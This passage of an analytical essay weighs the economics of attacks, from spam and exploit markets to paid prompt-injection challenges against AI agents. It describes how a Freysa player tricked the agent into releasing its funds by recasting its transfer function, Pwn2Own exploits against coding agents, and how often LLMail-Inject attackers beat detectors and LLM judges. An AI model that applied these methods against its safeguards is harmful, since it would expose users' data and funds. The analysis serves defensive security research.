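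On a machine that costs $1 a day, one second of computing costs slightly more than a thousandth of a cent, which is more than Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per email. A spammer who bought computers and earned what Storm did would therefore have lost money if each email required a one-second puzzle. A stolen machine, however, can solve 86,400 such puzzles a day, and Laurie and Clayton estimated that a million stolen machines needed to send only 47,000 emails each per day to produce all the world's spam.

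Clayton (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, objected to describing the use of stolen machines as a way to circumvent proof-of-work, because the scheme cannot distinguish good senders from bad ones. Several proposals tried to address this. Back suggested requiring proof-of-work only for the first email to a new correspondent, and Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring it only for mail that a filter flags as suspicious. CircleID describes a scheme by Camp and Liu that combines puzzles with a record of each machine's past behavior.

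These schemes spare honest senders by first identifying them, which is already a filter's purpose. They could still make a filter's mistakes less harmful, because an honest sender wrongly flagged would lose a few minutes of computing time instead of the message.

### A computational charge in 2025

*Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) revived proof-of-work for small internet-connected devices such as sensors. In its system, a gateway in front of the devices makes each unfamiliar client solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. The gateway also mixes decoys with real data, makes clients wait longer after each failure, and pads its replies so that stealing data uses more bandwidth. Devices with a certificate skip the puzzle. This largely answers Laurie and Clayton's objection about honest users, because the owner of a set of sensors knows in advance which devices to trust,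 whereas email systems have to accept messages from strangers.

In tests with 20 devices, the system slowed a password-guessing attack 32-fold and cut its success rate from 100 percent to 62 percent. The slowdown was only 4.2-fold for an attacker who combined several countermeasures.

In the paper's cost calculation, the puzzles themselves account for very little of the attacker's cost. The calculation assumes 10,000 attempts, plus 30 percent to allow for decoys. Each attempt requires an average of about half a million hash calculations and an eight-second delay, and the attacker's time is priced at $50 an hour. Singh and colleagues put the cost at $3.20 for computing and $144 for time, but their own inputs give $0.32 and about $1,444. The corrected total is about ten times theirs, and computing makes up only 0.02 percent of it.

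Nearly all the rest of the cost is a wage for time spent waiting, and without it the attack costs 32 cents. An attacker can avoid the wage by using a program, and 100 hijacked machines could divide the 29 hours of delay into about 17 minutes each. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a botnet of that size gets around per-address limits, but they count it as a 100-fold increase in the attacker's costs. That is reasonable if the attacker rents the machines at full price, but not if the attacker has stolen them.

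Singh and colleagues expect to deter only attackers who want money, stand to gain less than $10,000 and need repeated access. They exclude state attackers, insiders who already have access, and exploits that work in a single attempt. They expect the charge to give defenders more time to detect activists, but not to deter them.

A finished prompt injection is much like a single-attempt exploit, since the agent reads one email and either follows the instructions or doesn't. A charge per request might burden an attacker who tests thousands of drafts on the company's own service, but it would hardly affect one who already has a working injection.

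### Cutting off the payments

Defenders can try to stop spammers from getting paid instead of raising the cost of each message. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months, traced the shops behind them and tried to buy drugs, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each order, and the card issuer told them which bank had received the money.

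Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 reached payment authorization, and these went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods in the study, weighted by how much spam advertised them. Other parts of the business were easy to replace. A new web address cost less than $1 in bulk, and hosting could cost $30 a month. But a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

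Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks their study had identified. Investigators could update this blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could find new banks. The card networks and brand owners took a slightly different approach, based on complaints about particular sellers. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began a wave of these complaints that November. A brand owner would buy something to identify the seller's bank, and the card network would then threaten the bank with fines if it did not act.

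In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) attempted 676 orders from 40 sales programs over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. A seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The test purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars. The seller had to find another bank and would probably lose the deposit held by the old one, which could exceed $1 million. Banks often held 10 percent of revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines.

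Accounts also went out of use for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened next with and without a recorded complaint:

| Accounts that went out of use | Number | Next purchase through the same bank | Next purchase through a different bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
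| Drugs, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, and for software they also seem to have driven sellers out of business. One large software maker pursued every seller and complained again whenever a new account appeared. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software). Two programs kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other companies' software.

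The drug sellers withstood complaints better. After a complaint, they were no more likely to stop taking payments than sellers without one. Many disguised what they were selling, and the share of drug transactions with a false business category rose from about 10 percent at the start of the study to nearly 70 percent by the end. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generics to give brand owners less to complain about. Others demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, which also put off customers. One spammer reported that only about a tenth of his orders were going through after his program began asking for photo identification.

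The table is weaker evidence than the forum posts make it seem. It includes only 16 software accounts with complaints, the complaints weren't randomly assigned, and a failed purchase may mean only that the seller had recognized the researchers. Still, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016), a later study, supports the same conclusion. It found that a payment intervention against services that take websites offline for a fee could limit the sellers and make taking payments riskier.

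Cutting off the payoff worked better against counterfeit software than blocking messages did. A few months of persistent complaints nearly ended the trade, which had survived years of filtering. A filter lowers the spammer's chance of success only in the mailboxes it protects, so the spammer can write to others. Closing the seller's account eliminates the payoff from every mailbox until the seller finds another bank. The filters also helped, because a seller who earns $7.86 per million emails is less able to survive the loss of a large deposit.

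The method also depends on sellers having few other ways to get paid. In 2012 sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues reported that neither worked. Bitcoin is much more familiar now, so a seller who lost a bank account today might keep more customers.

### Attackers who sell nothing

Closing bank accounts works only against people who need them. A spy who wants a ministry's files has no customers to lose, and neither does a prankster or an activist. Someone who steals tax documents through an AI agent doesn't need the victim to pay, but usually has to sell the documents or use them for fraud, and banks may be able to interfere with either.

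The greeting-card emails are the closest these studies come to an attack that sells nothing. The results show how often recipients ran a program sent in bulk email, but not what an infected computer was worth to whoever controlled it. A criminal might have paid 18 cents for a computer that an intelligence agency would have spent millions to get into. The results also don't show how often a carefully researched email to one official would work.

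The studies can rule out proof-of-work as a deterrent to these attackers. If requiring extra computation doesn't stop a drug seller with stolen machines, it won't stop a state with the same machines and a more valuable target.

Limiting what an agent can access would also reduce what these attackers gain. None of the spam studies tested such a limit, because the spammer's income came from customers who chose to pay.

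## Prices paid for exploits and for flaws in AI agents

The spam studies measured what attackers earn. The price of a working attack is the most direct evidence of what it costs to break into a well-defended product. Software companies pay *bounties* to researchers who report flaws. Brokers buy *exploits*, which are working attacks built on one or more flaws, and resell them to governments. Companies and brokers both pay most for attacks that use a *zero-day*, a flaw the product's maker doesn't yet know about.

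Brokers offer more than $5 million for a complete takeover of an iPhone, while attacks on AI coding agents earned at most $40,000 each at a hacking contest in May 2026. Prices depend on much more than the search cost, F, so the phone is not necessarily more than a hundred times as hard to attack.

### What a price can reveal

When an exploit is sold, the buyer must have expected to gain more than the price, and people who sell exploits for a living must, on average, find them for less. The buyer's expected gain can be much larger than the seller's cost. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from court records, leaks and press reports, includes a Linux flaw that the researcher Charlie Miller sold in 2007. A US agency offered him $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without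 that condition. Another agency offered only $10,000, although Miller's cost of finding the flaw was the same whichever offer he took.

Ellis (2026) concludes in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw's price depends on the buyer and is not intrinsic. The flaw is worth the value of the access it gives that buyer, minus the costs of turning it into an attack, keeping the attack working and risking exposure.

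A company that offers a bounty sets the amount and uses the report to fix the flaw. The researcher takes no legal risk and usually gets public credit. A broker pays for secrecy, because the buyer can use the exploit only until somebody discovers and patches the flaw. According to CPO Magazine, a zero-day lasts about seven years on average, but only about a week once the manufacturer finds it.

Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* compares the two kinds of price. The company runs Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into fully updated products, and reports the flaws to the makers. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the prizes won in May 2026. The table compares some of these prizes with the public offers of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. The phone prizes in the table come from earlier contests.

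| Target | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense offer | Offer divided by prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange, a mail server | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Microsoft SharePoint, a document server | $100,000 | $250,000 | 2.5 |
| Windows, from ordinary user to full control | $30,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 |
| Linux, from ordinary user to full control | $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| Phone, complete takeover | $150,000–250,000 | $5–7 million | 20–47 |

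The phone ratio is partly misleading because Crowdfense's price is for a *zero-click* attack, which needs no action by the victim, while contestants are allowed to have the phone open a web page. For an attack through Apple's Safari browser, Crowdfense offers $2.5 million to $3.5 million, which is 10 to 23 times the prize. This ratio is still far higher than the one for a mail server, so no single multiplier converts contest prizes into broker prices.

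### The rising price of a phone exploit

Brokers kept their prices private until November 2015, when Zerodium published a list that Paganini (2015), in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*, called one of the most comprehensive views yet into the trade. Public figures for a complete phone takeover have risen steeply since a *Forbes* survey in 2012:

| Year | Source of the figure | iPhone | Android |
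|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *Forbes* survey | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | up to $5 million |

The top price for an iPhone exploit rose 28-fold in twelve years, or about 32 percent a year. ForkLog found Crowdfense still offering up to $7 million in 2026.

These prices are estimates and offers, and a broker can advertise an offer without ever paying it. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that rival brokers were probably paying more than their public lists showed, SecurityWeek reported. Ellis, who founded the bounty company Bugcrowd, called the $20 million "irrationally high", and by 2025 Zelenyuk had cut the offer to $2.5 million, according to the AI-compiled list.

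Confirmed sales are fewer than offers, and their prices are lower. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it bought a Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller had asked for $150,000, and an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500 instead of $100,000. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defense contractor, sold Operation Zero eight exploits for $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* contrasts that average with the $20 million offer, but the offer was for a complete phone takeover, and there is no evidence that Williams's exploits were of that kind. He had also stolen them from his employer, which had paid to find them. He mainly risked punishment, and a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

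Rising offers for phone exploits could mean that phones are getting harder to attack or that more governments want to attack them. Prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Apple's case for raising the cost

In 2025 Apple introduced a defense that it justified almost entirely as a way to raise attackers' costs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* notes that known phone spyware relies on memory corruption, which can happen when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it or keeps using memory after giving it up. An attacker who controls the misplaced data can take over the program.

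The new iPhones give small blocks of memory secret tags, and the chip blocks any request that doesn't carry the matching tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so a program that runs past the end of one block can't write to the next. When the phone reuses a block, it changes the tag, so a request with the old tag fails too. The system can shut down a program whose request fails. Apple also had to stop attackers from learning the tags through methods such as measuring tiny differences in how long the chip takes to respond.

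The stated goal was to make mercenary spyware, which companies develop and sell to governments, "immensely more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". Maintenance used to be easier because memory bugs were interchangeable. A company that lost one to a patch could swap in another and keep the rest of its *exploit chain*, the series of exploits that together take over a phone. Apple's attack team tried to rebuild real chains on the protected system and failed, even with new bugs. If every patch now forces a spyware company to start again, it has to pay most of F each time.

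The test is impressive but not independent, because Apple's own employees did it. They attacked the design for five years and included recent bugs they thought most likely to get through, but Apple published no estimate of the new cost. The full protection requires new hardware, which at launch meant the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, so a spy whose target carries an older phone doesn't have to defeat it.

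A month after the announcement, Apple said it would double its top bounty to $2 million, for a zero-click chain comparable to mercenary spyware. Bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Apple also raised the maximum for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million and cut rewards for kinds of attack it rarely sees in the real world. The amounts therefore reflect both how hard each attack is and what Apple most wants to learn about.

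Some of Apple's rewards have never been claimed. Nobody has reported a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check for malicious programs, that needs no action by the user, though Apple now offers $100,000 for one. By Schechter's reasoning, an unclaimed reward suggests that the attack costs more than the reward, unless somebody has found a bypass and chosen to use it instead of reporting it.

AI may already be lowering the attack costs that Apple raised. Schneier on Security's *macOS kernel memory corruption exploit* (2026) describes a small team that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to build an exploit for the core of the Mac's operating system in under a week, on a chip with the new protection. Spyware would need to combine such an exploit with others to take over a phone remotely, but Apple had spent five years making exploits of this kind expensive to build.

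### Whether high prices keep states out

Governments have kept buying as prices have risen. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for an exploit to unlock a single iPhone, and Mexico's government has disclosed 31 contracts, worth $61 million in total, for spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Almost any government could afford these sums.

NSO's price list, leaked in 2016, shows how a buyer's costs grow with the number of targets. A customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per target. Another hundred targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. These correspond to the fixed cost F and the marginal cost c, except that NSO could spread the cost of its exploits over all its customers. At $8,000 per target, spying on a thousand people costs about $8 million, which many governments can afford, while spying on a million costs $8 billion.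 Prices like these limit how many people a state can target, but the state can still afford to target a prominent dissident.

Both the price of an exploit and the risk of exposing it limit its use. Suppose a spyware company pays $7 million for a chain and loses it the first time a victim or a researcher notices. If each use has a 1 percent chance of exposing the chain, the company can expect about 100 uses, at $70,000 each. At 10 percent, it can expect about ten, at $700,000 each. Better detection can therefore raise the cost per target tenfold without changing the exploit's price.

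Buyers can also share an exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware companies and suspected state attackers have used the same iPhone exploit chain in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. Sharing can lower each buyer's cost, but every extra campaign gives investigators another chance to find the chain.

States do seem to respond to price when a cheaper method would work. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet *edge device*, such as a firewall that connects an office to the internet. That is at most a fiftieth of what it offers for an iPhone exploit. Trend Micro argues that edge devices are underpriced for the access they give, and that cost-conscious state attackers prefer them because they can afford to lose an exploit. A simpler explanation for the low price is that flaws in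 these devices are easy to find, so sellers have to compete and can't charge what the access is worth. An exploit for an AI agent could likewise be cheap and still do great harm.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own Berlin paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws over three days. One category covered coding agents, which write and run software at a user's request. Ten of the eleven attempts on them worked:

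| Target | Attempts | Worked on stage | Full wins | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 5 | 4 | 3 | $40,000, $20,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 4 | 0 | $20,000, $20,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 2 | $30,000, $15,000 |

The five successes that weren't full wins were *collisions*, meaning that the contestants used a flaw someone had already reported, for which the contest pays less. All ten prizes totaled $205,000, while a single escape from the protective sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser earned $175,000 and a takeover of Exchange earned $200,000. The Edge attack linked four bugs and the Exchange attack three, whereas the $40,000 attack on Codex needed only one. Apart from the prize amounts, these bug counts are some evidence that Codex was easier to break.

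The prizes are a poor measure of difficulty because the organizers set them in advance and pay the full amount only for the first success against a target. A random draw decides who goes first. Childs reported that the fourth successful attack on Windows 11 earned $7,500, a quarter of what the first had earned, although the later contestant may have worked just as hard. The $20,000 that Codex attacks earned on the second and third days reflects the same rule.

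The contest also required more than a successful prompt injection for a prize. The rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) had contestants attack a coding agent through something they controlled, such as a web page or code repository, so hidden instructions could be the first step. But the rules excluded model outputs that cross no security boundary and attacks that work only when the user has turned off permission checks.

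The public descriptions mostly point to ordinary software flaws. The first Codex win used a CWE-150 bug, in which a program fails to neutralize special control characters in its input. Childs reported that in another win, the contestant "abused an external control" to make Codex open many calculator programs, the usual proof that an attacker can run anything. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three products to overpowered developer tools beneath the agents and to misplaced trust, with agents asking users to approve risks they may be unable to judge. The details could not yet be published, so injected text may have played a part in some wins. But programmers can fully fix faulty handling of control characters, which they cannot do for prompt injection.

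The closest thing to a prize for prompt injection was a $50,000 bonus for making Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data or take an action. A contestant also had to exploit an Office program to claim it, and the published results include no attempt on Office.

### What OpenAI and Google pay for

OpenAI pays directly for prompt injections through its Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers indirect prompt injections that make a user's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least 50 percent of the time. Ordinary jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, don't qualify. The maximum reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides the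 amount of each reward.

The 50 percent rule makes sense for engineers who have to reproduce a problem before they can fix it, but it excludes many attacks that criminals would find profitable. In the earlier example of a mass email attack, even a 1 percent success rate could pay. An injection that works 10 percent of the time would earn a mass attacker far more, but OpenAI would pay its finder nothing. The bounty is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding the less reliable injections that suit a mass attack.

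Google bases its rewards on what the attacker achieves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the 2025 program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks on their own, because Google considers a bounty the wrong way to handle problems with a model's content. The program covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, which earn up to $20,000 in flagship products such as the Gemini app and up to $15,000 in standard ones. Attacks that leak sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier. A prompt injection would apparently earn a reward only if it led to harm of this kind, so one that made Gemini alter a user's files could earn the top award. Google has since added rewards for flaws in the AI features of its Chrome browser.

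Typical payments are well below the maximum. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned just over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is roughly $5,700 per report.

Apple's top bounty is 100 times Google's top AI award and about 267 times OpenAI's. Some of that gap is probably due to difficulty, since a zero-click phone attack needs several exploits that work together, whereas an injection may be a paragraph of text. Apple also has to compete, at least loosely, with brokers who offer millions for the same work, while OpenAI and Google face no comparable public offer.

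### More entries than the contests could take

The Berlin contest drew a record number of submissions, and the organizers had to turn teams away. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that some rejected researchers took their findings directly to the vendors and others began publishing their exploits.

The organizers restricted who could enter the next contest, in Ireland that October, because of an "overwhelming amount of registrations" for Berlin, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*. Contestants now needed at least $15,000 in past earnings from Trend Micro's bounty program or its contests, with up to ten exceptions for newcomers, and registration would close at 80 entries. The contest still paid $1,262,000 for 98 new flaws, according to Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*. That is about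 $12,900 per flaw, compared with $27,600 at the previous contest in Berlin and $38,500 at the 2025 Berlin contest. The targets differed each time, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of how prices changed. Attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone earned $560,000 of the Irish total, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*.

AI probably contributed to the flood, although Childs did not name it as the cause. Every team Trend Micro asked in Berlin had used a language model. Nearly all had used one to write the required paper, and many had used coding agents to look for bugs. Those agents raised many false alarms, but they read code much faster than a person can.

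When bugs become cheaper to find, a fixed prize stays the same and more teams try to enter. More teams wanted to compete than the organizers could admit, so many of them evidently expected to find a bug for less than the prize was worth to them. The number of entries may therefore be a better indicator of falling search costs than the prize money. Restricting entry also weakens Schechter's argument from unclaimed rewards, because a prize may now go unclaimed when the person who could win it lacks the required $15,000 in past earnings. When rejected researchers publish working exploits, everyone else can use them at almost no search cost until the maker releases a patch.

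The collisions offer defenders some hope. Anderson's defender had little chance of finding the same bug as the attacker, but in Berlin five of the ten successful attacks on coding agents used a flaw that somebody had already found. Searchers who keep finding the same flaws may be running out of easy ones, and an exploit that others will soon rediscover is worth less to a broker. But ten attacks are a small sample, and contestants with similar tools may look in the same places. Finding a flaw first also helps only if it gets fixed. In at least two of the five collisions, the maker already knew about the flaw, and the attack still worked on stage.

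### No public price for an injection

The Crowdfense and Zerodium lists that Trend Micro reproduces cover phones, computers, servers and routers, but not AI agents. None of the roughly 150 prices in the AI-compiled list is for a prompt injection.

Attackers may not need to buy injections from a broker because their own staff can write one in an afternoon. If so, the effort of finding one deters hardly anyone. Injections may also stop working too soon to be worth buying. A broker's price for an exploit depends on months or years of secret use, but a company can disable an injection by retraining its model, even without having seen the injection. Anyone who intercepts an injection can also copy it, because it is readable text. A short working life would be a partial success for defenders, but it wouldn't protect a victim whose documents an attacker can steal in an afternoon.

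The trade may also exist in private. Crowdfense lists several products without a price, and Zelenyuk's remark suggests that public lists lag behind real offers. Governments may instead already have other ways into the same mailboxes. The lack of a public price fits all of these explanations, so it isn't evidence that agents are safe or that they are easy to attack.

Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the country's security agencies, put the price of breaking into one email inbox at $10,000 to $75,000. An injection that made an official's AI agent forward the official's mail would provide similar access. Even the lowest of those prices is more than OpenAI's maximum payment of $7,500 for reporting such an attack. Few researchers sell to spy agencies or would want to, but a company like i-Soon could recover several thousand dollars spent searching for a working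 injection from a single inbox.

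## Public challenges to hack an AI agent for money

Since 2024, several organizers have offered cash to anyone who can get an AI agent to break its rules. Prompt injections have no published market price, but these organizers usually disclose the prize (V), any charge per attempt (c), and how many attempts failed, which gives a rough estimate of p.

### Freysa, where every attempt cost money

In November 2024 a group of developers launched Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay to try direct prompt injection by sending it a message, and the first player to make it transfer the pot would keep the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, each message raised the price of the next by 0.78 percent, and 70 percent of every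 fee went into the pot. After 195 players had sent 482 messages, one player got the model to treat its function for releasing money as a function for accepting it, offered a donation, and won $47,316.

Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that the final message cost $444.36. At that price, a message is worth sending only if its chance of winning is above 0.94 percent, or about 1 in 106. Players succeeded once in 482 messages, or 0.21 percent, which would make the expected return on the last message $98. One success is weak evidence of the true rate, which could have been anywhere from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130 if every message had the same chance. Even the top of that range is below the break-even rate.

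The fee rule gives an estimate of what the players spent altogether:

10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

Seventy percent of the estimated fees is $37,000. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's documentation, gives a starting pot of $3,000, which would make the prize about $40,000. Working back from the actual prize instead gives total fees of about $63,000. Players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency, and changes in its dollar price may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. On either estimate, the average message cost more than $100, and players paid more in total than the winner received.

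The same rule shows how the bet changed as the game went on:

| Message | Fee | Pot | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,100 | 0.53% |
| 200 | $47 | $6,300 | 0.74% |
| 300 | $102 | $11,300 | 0.90% |
| 400 | $222 | $22,200 | 1.00% |
| 482 | $420 | $40,100 | 1.05% |

The fee rose 42-fold, but the chance of winning that a player needed to break even only about tripled, because most of each fee went into the prize. With no winner, that chance would have leveled off at about 1.1 percent. The fee would have reached its $4,500 cap around message 790, and each later attempt would have been a better bet than the last because the pot would have kept growing. Someone who thought they had a 2 percent chance of winning had a reason to play at any point in the game. A charge deters much less when it also increases what the attacker can win. Proof-of-work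 doesn't have this problem, because the computing time it demands goes to nobody.

Players had good reasons to pay even though the average message was a losing bet. The 0.21 percent is an average over clever and hopeless messages, so a skilled player could reasonably expect to do better. Freysa's instructions and source code were also public, so a player could test drafts on a private copy for very little and pay the official price only for the best one. These tests would have been imperfect because the documentation didn't specify the exact model. If the winner did this, the $444 was only the cost of delivery, and the search cost, F, was hours of work that the game's accounts don't include.

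The game also offered a consolation payout if nobody won, with a larger share for whoever sent the last message. But the closing timer started only after 1,500 attempts, so the payout can't have mattered much to anyone at message 482. Some players presumably treated the fee as the price of a lottery ticket.

For the next round, Act II, the developers cut the maximum fee to $20. They explained, in answers supplied in the agent's name to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, that the cost of the first round had scared many people away. Act II paid out $12,920, so a $20 message needed a 0.15 percent chance of winning to break even, about a sixth of what the final message in the first round had needed. Somebody won Act II with a trick similar to the one that won the first round. The high fee had mostly kept out casual players, and keeping them out does little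 for security.

A later game with the same format drew far more people. Stormrae (2026), the company that ran it, announced that 14,959 players sent 64,526 prompts to an agent called King Arthur, and that five of them won a total of more than $28,000. That is one success per 12,900 prompts, a rate 27 times lower than Freysa's. If the winnings came entirely from the 70 percent of sales that went into the pot, a prompt cost about 62 cents on average. Newer models may be harder to fool, but cheap prompts also attract people who haven't thought much about what to write, and the two effects can't be separated using only the totals.

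### HackMyClaw, where attempts were free

In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to attack it with indirect prompt injections sent by email. The agent, named Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI assistants, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to a file of secrets and about 15 lines of instructions never to reveal them or act on commands in emails. Entry was free, and the first person to obtain the file's contents would win a bounty, which began at $100 of Irarrázaval's own money. Sponsors had raised it to $1,000 by February 26, according to the contest's page, hackmyclaw (2026).

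Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. The contest stayed open, and Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, relayed a later total of 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people. By the later count, Irarrázaval's bill for running the model had risen from $200 to $500, and nobody had obtained the secrets.

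The bill works out at 5 to 8 cents per email, and the defender paid it. Google also suspended Irarrázaval's account for three days because of the volume of incoming mail. He kept his secrets through 6,000 emails even though attacking was free, so the price of an attempt did not protect them. Freysa's developers made every attempt expensive and still lost the pot within 482 messages.

Irarrázaval thinks nobody succeeded probably because the model was strong, and he wished he had tested weaker ones for comparison. But in *BrokenClaw Part 7*, another researcher, veganmosfet, compromised a test installation of the same framework by email in eight of ten runs, even though it used a newer Claude model. The model's strength therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some feature of the contest must also have protected Fiu.

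The small prize is one possible explanation. Sending an email was free, but writing a good one took time. If ten minutes of work is worth $5, a ten-minute attempt needs a 5 percent chance of success to be worthwhile at the original $100 bounty and 0.5 percent at $1,000. The latter is in the same range as Freysa. Most of the emails arrived before the bounty reached $1,000, so the contest hardly tested what the larger sum would attract. Someone able to compromise OpenClaw reliably might also have found more profitable uses for the skill, since OpenAI alone pays up to $7,500 for an injection against its own agents.

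Fiu also read its mail in batches, at first every hour and later every three hours. If the first 4,000 emails arrived evenly, an hourly check would have brought in more than 50, nearly all trying to obtain the same file. After a few hundred attacks, the model began skipping emails as likely injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. By about the 500th email, it had recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A real attacker's email would arrive among invoices and meeting requests, with nothing around it to suggest an attack. Some of the 4,000 emails also barely tested the agent, because the model skipped them.

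Fiu normally sent no replies, so attackers learned only that an attempt had failed. The average sender made about three attempts, and Irarrázaval described most of what he saw as one-shot efforts. He thought a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one sending 20 variations at once. Of the four explanations, limited feedback and few attempts has the best independent support, because a Microsoft contest had already shown that attackers can succeed with a little feedback and a few hundred tries.

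A larger prize has also gone unclaimed. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which people chatted with an agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it pay someone its policy didn't allow. The hardest level carried a $5,000 prize, and none of the 853 attacks on it succeeded. The agent had an authorization layer for payments, so fooling the model wasn't necessarily enough. By Schechter's reasoning, the unclaimed prize suggests that breaking the system costs more than $5,000. But 97.7 percent of the contest's attacks came in its first week and only 99 came in the following months, so the months the prize stayed unclaimed after that week add little evidence about the cost.

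### LLMail-Inject and the number of tries

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's contest of the same name, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants had to write an email that made a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. The attacker's email had to get past a defense and trigger the sending tool with exactly the right recipient and text. In some scenarios it also had to rank high enough in a mailbox search for the model to see it, and in the hardest one it had to steal a figure from another email.

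The first phase had 40 levels, combining four such scenarios, five defenses and two models. Participants knew how each defense worked. They couldn't see the model's answer, but after every attempt the website showed them which steps had succeeded. Teams competed for a pool of $10,000, with extra points for solving a level early or solving one that few others had, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, a post by Microsoft's security response team. The second phase offered $6,000.

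The challenge drew 461,640 attempts from 839 people, with 370,724 of the attempts in the first phase. About 3,000 first-phase attempts, or 0.8 percent, succeeded completely. Detectors stopped another 21,400 that would otherwise have succeeded, or about seven of every eight attacks good enough to work. The detectors also made attackers weaken their emails. Of the emails that detectors caught, 19 percent triggered the sending tool, compared with 4 percent of those that got through. Wording forceful enough to control the model was easier to detect.

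For the economics of an attack, the more useful figures are how many teams eventually got through and how long they took:

| Defense | Teams that beat it in the hardest scenario | Average tries before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the email's text | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change in the model's internal state | 44% | 159 |
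| A second language model acting as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | not reported |

The first column is for GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models, and the second covers all four scenarios and both models. Most teams beat the text classifier even though under 1 percent of attempts succeeded, because they lost only time when an attempt failed.

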